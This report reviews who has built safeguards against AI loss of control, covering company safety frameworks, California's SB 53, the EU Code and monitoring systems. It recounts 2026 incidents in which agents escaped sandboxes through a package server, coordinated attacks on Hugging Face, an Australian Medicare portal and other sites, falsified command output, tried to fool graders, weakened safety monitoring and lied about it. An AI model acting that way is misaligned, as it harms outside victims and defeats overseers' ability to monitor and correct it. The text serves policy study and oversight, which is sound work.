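# Whether anyone besides AI developers has produced safeguards against loss of control

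## What is loss of control, and what counts as a safeguard against it?

Loss of control means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system operates outside the direction of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The concern is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It remained hypothetical for decades. Then in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

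By then AI companies, legislatures, regulators, government institutes, independent testers and scientific panels had all produced measures against the risk. People disagree about how much of the protection comes from anyone other than the companies, partly because they use "loss of control" for things as different as a deleted database and the end of humanity.

### The terms

The two definitions of loss of control that are most influential in policy differ in how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries, limits the term to cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, has a much lower threshold and covers the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

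In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) applied the EU wording and the wording in the international report's previous edition to a real case in which a coding AI wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU wording arguably covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the international report's wording does not, because regaining control was simple.

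Stix and her co-authors at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposed a scale to clear up the confusion. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could roughly estimate the cost of the damage in only 12. The lowest level is a "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain and which they limit to about $1.4 billion of damage. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

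For questions of law and oversight, the useful definition falls somewhere in the middle and depends mostly on the word "readily". If a coding agent deletes a database and its user then closes the program, something has gone badly wrong, but the user regains control within a minute. If agents work for days against their developer's wishes before the developer notices, the developer lacks control for those days, even though someone who knew could have shut the agents down at any moment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo, calls the agent incidents of 2026 the first real-world series of bounded cases. That label overstates the damage in the best-known incident, where Hugging Face reported the loss of several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it fits better given how long OpenAI took to notice.

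It also matters whose control is at stake. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody in particular. The owner of that database lost control of the coding agent, but the agent's developer could still have retrained it or taken it off the market.

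Loss of control can occur without the AI system doing anything hostile. In what researchers call passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions until nobody can follow them any longer. In active loss of control, the system's behaviour circumvents or opposes human oversight. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) draws a similar line between accidental and adversarial cases. It proposes circuit breakers for accidents and an escalating response for a system that works against its operators.

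Misalignment is different from loss of control, though people often confuse them. A misaligned system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned, but the researchers had not lost control of it, because they could end the game.

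Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, and that a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough. Developers can therefore build safeguards into the model's training or into the containment and monitoring around it. Stix and colleagues are less sure that good training would be enough, because even a well-aligned system might sometimes malfunction and, depending on where it is used, do as much harm as a misaligned one.

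A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, because it can be measured. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models being tested in July 2026, is an example.

Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Internal deployment can go wrong before the public has heard of the model. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts how Anthropic discovered that its Mythos model, then in internal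 use, had gained unauthorised access when one of its researchers, at lunch in a park, got an email from the model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so the statute needs the separate phrase "internal use" to cover models used only inside the company.

### Misuse, malfunction and the overlap with security

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what that person asks, as when a criminal gets a model to write attack software. The British government's AI Security Institute has one team for misuse and two others, on control and alignment, for loss of control, according to its publication *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The work is separate because safeguards against misuse are meant to keep bad actors from getting help and were not built to withstand a model that is itself trying to subvert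 them. The two problems would overlap if a person deliberately told a system to escape human control, because misuse would then cause the loss of control.

Ordinary malfunction covers the mistakes that AI systems routinely make, such as citing court precedents that do not exist. A lawyer can check the citation, discard the answer and ask again. Severity is a poor way to distinguish malfunction from loss of control, because a wrong medical answer might kill a patient while the developer can still correct the model or switch it off.

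The same event can be both a security breach and a loss of control, because the two terms describe different relationships. In a breach, an intruder gets into a victim's systems without permission. Loss of control concerns an AI system and the people responsible for it. In July, Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack and went to the police before it knew whose software was behind it. For OpenAI, the same event was a failure to govern its own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". If an OpenAI employee had ordered the intrusion, Hugging Face would have suffered the same breach, but it would not have been a loss of control.

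Some experts dispute even this description. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who thinks the agent cheated at its task rather than running amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replies that "rogue" is fair if it refers to behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to pass a test. Hobbhahn seems right, because loss of control requires neither malice nor rebellion. It is enough for a system to cheat at its assigned task in ways its developer would have forbidden and does not manage to stop.

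### Safeguards

A safeguard, taken broadly, is anything that makes loss of control less likely, less harmful or easier to reverse. That includes the walls of a test environment, and it also includes a statute, a research grant or a fine. A narrower definition, one that admitted only walls and off switches, would decide the argument in advance, since developers are the ones who install those. The broad definition has the opposite fault of letting a research paper count for as much as a recall order. It helps to sort measures by what they do, and there are six jobs to be done:

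1. Producing knowledge, which means finding out how systems escape control and what holds them. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-replication in models up to mid-2025, and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", largely because the laboratory tests resembled real use too little. The AI Security Institute offers outside researchers grants of up to £200,000.
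2. Setting a standard, which means deciding what a developer must do or how much risk is too much. For the safety chapter of the EU Code, independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed led the drafting, as their statement on a Future of Life Institute website explains.
3. Disclosing, to the public or to an authority. OpenAI's published account of the July breach is an example.
4. Checking, by someone other than the developer. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.
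5. Stopping, which means halting a system or taking it out of use. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026, extend to recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers are closer to the switch. After the breach OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible.
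6. Penalising the developer or compensating the victim. SB 53 creates civil penalties; a damages claim by a hacked company would also belong here.

These safeguards depend on one another. Nobody can fine a developer unless a standard exists and someone has detected a breach of it. Research does not restrain an AI system until someone acts on the findings.

Three questions need separate answers for every measure, whatever its job: who wrote it, whether it binds the developer, and whether it works without the developer's cooperation. Outsiders wrote METR's investigation, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark. But the investigation bound OpenAI to nothing and could not have taken place if OpenAI had refused access. Outsiders also led the drafting of the EU Code. Companies may decline to follow it, but they must still fulfil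 the duties in the AI Act that the Code explains how to meet. The Commission can demand information and access to models from a company that is unwilling to provide them.

### A law that holds companies to their own rules

A safeguard often has several authors. For example, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the legislation archive AGORA, reproduces the statute. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

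Companies invented these frameworks, and the legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that the major developers had already made them a voluntary industry practice. An expert working group then argued for a "trust, but verify" approach, and the bill drew on its recommendations, according to a press release on the California State Senate website. Legislators made the frameworks compulsory and listed ten matters each must address, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. Each company still writes its own framework and decides which level of capability counts as dangerous and what happens when a model reaches it.

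A developer might promise in its framework not to run any new model on the company's research systems until tests show that the model cannot get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it. Before SB 53, breaking this promise would have embarrassed the developer somewhat. Now breaking it is illegal, and so is making a misleading public statement about having kept it. But if the developer promises only that a senior manager will consider the test results, it can keep that promise and change almost nothing. It can also replace a strong promise with a weak one, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

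So the law holds a company strictly to its commitments but gives it wide latitude in choosing them. The law works only partly without the company's help. Anyone can see whether a framework is on a website, but mostly insiders know whether engineers followed it on a given day. This makes the statute's protection for whistleblowers more important than it may look.

The EU Code has the same mixed origins. As AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, companies must decide in advance what levels of risk they will accept, keep their models below those levels, and document this in a framework much like their existing policies. The Code goes beyond those policies in places, for instance by requiring companies to examine what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

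### Two readings of the record

One reading is that outsiders added little beyond company policy. Lawmakers made compulsory the documents that companies were already writing, but let the companies decide what went in them. Booth reported that no law required OpenAI to disclose the July breach or governed the security of internal deployments. The second claim is slightly too strong, because SB 53 requires a company's framework to address internal use, though it sets no level of security. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies disclose how much of their research they have handed over to AI agents only voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures. On this reading, there are few other safeguards when a company's own defences fail, as OpenAI's did when the July agents got out.

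On another reading, outsiders have built a real but incomplete layer of oversight. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that others can monitor and enforce. The same promise is a stronger safeguard when breaking it carries a penalty than when a company can quietly drop it. Some outside measures also have no counterpart in any company's policy, such as the Commission's power to demand access to a model. July 2026 is also a somewhat unfair test, because the Commission's enforcement powers started less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

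Both sides can accept the same list of measures, but they disagree about what companies would have done without them. If a company would have published its framework anyway, the statute requiring it has changed little so far, though it may matter later if the company is tempted to stop publishing. Better evidence that outsiders have produced safeguards would be an outside test that delayed a release, an incident report that a company filed against its own wishes, or an order that took a model out of service.

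## What did AI developers build for themselves?

AI developers produced the first safeguards against loss of control. They began with safety frameworks, and have since published assessments of whether their models might sabotage their developers and built automated systems to monitor the AI agents they use internally. These safeguards are the baseline for judging what outsiders contributed.

### How a safety framework works

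Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

All three frameworks work in much the same way. The company picks a dangerous capability and describes the level at which it would become a serious threat, called the capability threshold. It then tests new models to see how close they come. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company must apply certain mitigations, such as tighter security around the weights or closer monitoring. Finally, somebody in the company decides whether those mitigations are good enough to release the model or use it in-house.

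In August 2026, OpenAI publicly applied its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It then required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and eleven days later many training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet the standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

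Hacking ability matters for loss of control because a model that can break into other people's computers may also be able to break out of its own. Fortune (2026) explained that a High cyber rating should therefore already trigger protections against a model that behaves deceptively or unpredictably during heavy internal use. But OpenAI had not specified a response to a Critical rating when it adopted the current thresholds in April 2025, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

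The companies differ in who makes the final decision, but in every case those people belong to the company or its own governing bodies. At Google DeepMind, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must review and approve it before general release (Google DeepMind, February 2025). At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. They need approval from both the board and the Trust only when they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

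### The promises made at Seoul

Governments tried early on to make frameworks an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 AI companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, no inspector checked them, and breaking them carried no penalty.

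About a dozen of the 20 companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI had produced only a draft, and some companies, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, had published nothing. This is a fair result for a promise that nobody could enforce, and it suggests that governments can get companies to act by asking publicly. It is hard to know how much difference the request made, since the three leading developers already had frameworks by the time of the summit.

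The promise not to build was harder to keep, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since loosened it to account for competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that under the framework OpenAI revised in April 2025, the company might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise when it completely rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The policy therefore has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what the whole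 industry ought to do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up its research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has fallen behind them on safety. Anthropic says it might pause in other cases but doesn't commit to doing so.

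In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, on balance prefers honesty about such constraints to promises a company won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right to me, but they leave little of the Seoul promise intact.

### What the frameworks require on loss of control

The companies have worked out their rules most fully for automated AI research. They fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input, perhaps too fast for people to check one model before the next arrives.

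A model would meet Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and if further acceleration looks likely. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, while a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

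A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement roughly when it helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. It reaches the Critical threshold when it fully automates AI research or makes progress about five times as fast as in 2024.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. It plans to report regularly on the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk. It expects to be able to argue convincingly that such sabotage will not happen, but does not guarantee it.

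OpenAI treats several of the behaviours closest to loss of control more lightly. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company classed hiding capabilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and resisting shutdown as "research" categories. OpenAI studies these behaviours but has not tied them to thresholds like those for cyberattacks. Loss of control does appear by name in a separate May 2026 document explaining how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026), which is slight evidence of outside influence on what it puts in writing.

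Anthropic has also relaxed its rules on model autonomy. Until October 2024, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. The company now has no separate threshold for that ability.

Google DeepMind has moved the other way, at least in its written policy. In September 2025 it extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025). That version still called the misalignment levels exploratory and set no explicit limit on acceptable risk for them. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has capability levels and a mitigation approach for misalignment, which it treats together with automated research. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but calls the new section on governance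 thin and finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgment.

### Reports on whether the models might turn on their makers

In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the models it had deployed that summer, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. By February 2026, it was finding it harder to show that its models fell short of the automated-research threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted that the assessment had become more subjective than the company liked. It therefore published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The February rewrite then required broader Risk Reports every three to six months.

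The second of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), makes its case on misalignment through four linked claims. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. If something does go wrong, other safeguards will probably limit the damage.

Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment that it has missed. Its case therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence for that claim.

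Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This suggests that the company was not trying only to reassure people.

OpenAI has concentrated on individual incidents and training runs. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to codify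 the practice.

### Watching the agents

Monitoring is the most practical of the companies' safeguards because it can detect an agent's misbehavior as it happens. Before the July breach, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. In August it made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools that involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

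Automated detectors that use little computing power check everything and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, a considerable expense that no law specifically required.

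OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Outside testers had found gaps in the monitoring system that summer, so the improvement was not entirely OpenAI's own work.

Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had used its monitoring system on about a million coding tasks by June 2026. Most of the behaviour the system flagged came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or went too far in trying to finish the task. Anthropic reviews its internal agents' activity after the fact and blocks some actions outright.

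### For and against self-governance

Developers know their own systems best and can act on that knowledge quickly. After the July breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. A regulator would have had to learn that these runs existed before it could order a pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also argues that companies copy one another's safety measures to attract staff and customers, in a "Race to the Top". Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This is a chief executive's account of their own strategy, but it is consistent with the spread of safety frameworks from one company to about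 a dozen. Looser commitments can spread in the same way, as GovAI fears.

The argument against these frameworks is that companies set, interpret and revise their own limits. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, so the company itself decides whether it has complied. Fortune reported that some experts questioned, after the July breach, whether OpenAI had properly put in place the internal misalignment safeguards required by its own High rating.

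A minor example from Anthropic shows how this works without bad faith. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse, but it also decided for itself that the risk was minimal and that the interval should be extended to six months. Its reason for the extension, that rushed tests are worse tests, is sensible.

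The automated-research threshold is a more serious case. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its August report. The July change made clear that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In the August report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

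On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to declare this while preparing to sell shares, which counts against the suspicion that it changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. However, the declaration appeared in an amended share prospectus, a document governed by securities law, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic also withheld some of its forecasts from the public, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

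It is also unclear how much the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The company's promises to delay and its strictest requirement for outside review apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. A day before the declaration, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not. Its plans for this stage include keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But in the prospectus, Anthropic says only that it is still evaluating the implications.

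Anthropic does not argue that self-governance is enough. In its policy, it describes third-party oversight of all frontier developers as probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Amodei now wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, and to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement.

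## What happened when AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026?

Most of the known 2026 cases happened at OpenAI during training or testing, and the company often found out weeks or months later. The July breach of Hugging Face is by far the best documented, because OpenAI and METR each published an investigation of it on 26 August.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had asked its agents to take a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 exercises, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to capture a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

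Many of the exercises may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and many turned to a server that supplied them with software packages. They could use it to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes, and its security flaws gave them a route to the internet.

This had been going on for two months before the attack, as OpenAI later reconstructed:

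- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left the first known message on the server, asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
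- **5 July:** The server had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and replaced it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when OpenAI replaced the server, although responders had found it about a week earlier.

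On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they expanded their access from one part of those systems to administrator-level access across several. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also altered another private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

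METR attributes about 95% of these agents to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributes the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role through a separate attack on 19 July, when agents took administrator control of part of its research infrastructure and set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the first intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day.

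### What METR found

OpenAI gave the investigators from METR and Redwood Research two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. They also received 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol use for the analysis.

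They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent with a large computing budget assigned hundreds of tasks. Others set up mailboxes and a system of vetoes, and some began signing their messages cryptographically to guard against impersonation.

The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify them, so most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

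Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents set limits. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because that would amount to manipulating a person. In its search, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

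The agents also learned to falsify the record of what they had done. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made a command appear to return something it had not. All the cases METR found were small tests, in which the agents reasoned about tricking the automated grader. METR saw very little reasoning about how to deceive people.

That last finding is less reliable than the message counts. METR had far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also could not run the main research model themselves.

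OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the published account. The agreement excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did over about a week in July, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

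### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's technical report covers much of what METR could not, particularly the agents' training. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward for a correct answer. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main research model. Agents also learned in training to leave notes for one another in places not meant for notes, and the more serious uses of these notes rose sharply. This account reflects badly on OpenAI, so it is probably true, but it relies on the company's own review of its records.

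OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions online. METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. METR warns that these motives were often hard to tell apart, so the two accounts may differ only in emphasis.

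OpenAI's and METR's accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to falsify the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR found falsified output in transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two may be describing different logs, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI also calculates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but staff received the alert of 27 June and still let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause anything they cannot quickly clear addresses this failure more directly than better detection does.

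### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed the events from documents tabled in parliament.

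Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, another four weeks later and nearly 12 weeks after the breach. It did so by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public.

The agency was slow as well. Its staff first saw OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it was sent and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Most of the delay was still OpenAI's, and the agency could hardly have known from an email about a "security vulnerability" in its general inbox that this was the first incident of its kind in the country.

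The known harm was limited. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of some program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI also told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

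### The wiki and the other published cases

Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by the agents and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

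OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that, according to unnamed employees, staff had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment it had already published. It said it had treated the Hugging Face breach differently because that breach affected others' security.

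This distinction gave OpenAI a reason to keep quiet about the behaviour that came before the breach. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported evidence of agent activity on 12 more websites. Agents had requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times and, in doing so, exposed a user's access key in a public log.

OpenAI then began publishing cases under its new disclosure process, and the total had reached 19 by 16 October. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the cases dated from May or June. The four newest took place in June, and OpenAI did not know about three until August or September.

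OpenAI rated two of these four cases as critical. In one, an internal model doing research got around the controls that had first blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The model repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical but carried on. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them.

In a third, smaller case, on 26 June, a model related to GPT-5.6 Sol needed money to complete a test. It found publicly available details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it. The model reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

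In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. This is worrying because developers increasingly depend on AI models to check the work of other models, as METR had just done in its investigation.

OpenAI described two more recent cases on 20 October, according to ABC News. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it.

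### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI appears so often in this record partly because it has published so much since July. Some of Anthropic's agents also escaped. One of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and by the end of July the company was already reporting breaches similar to OpenAI's, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. The Decoder, citing METR, reported that Anthropic's agents had been trying to cheat on assigned tasks.

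Anthropic had also disclosed smaller incidents before the summer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from the documents Anthropic publishes about its new models, 13 of them involving Mythos Preview. Only three in the same group came from OpenAI. These counts depend more on what each company chose to write down than on whose models behave worse.

### Bad aims, too much persistence or weak walls?

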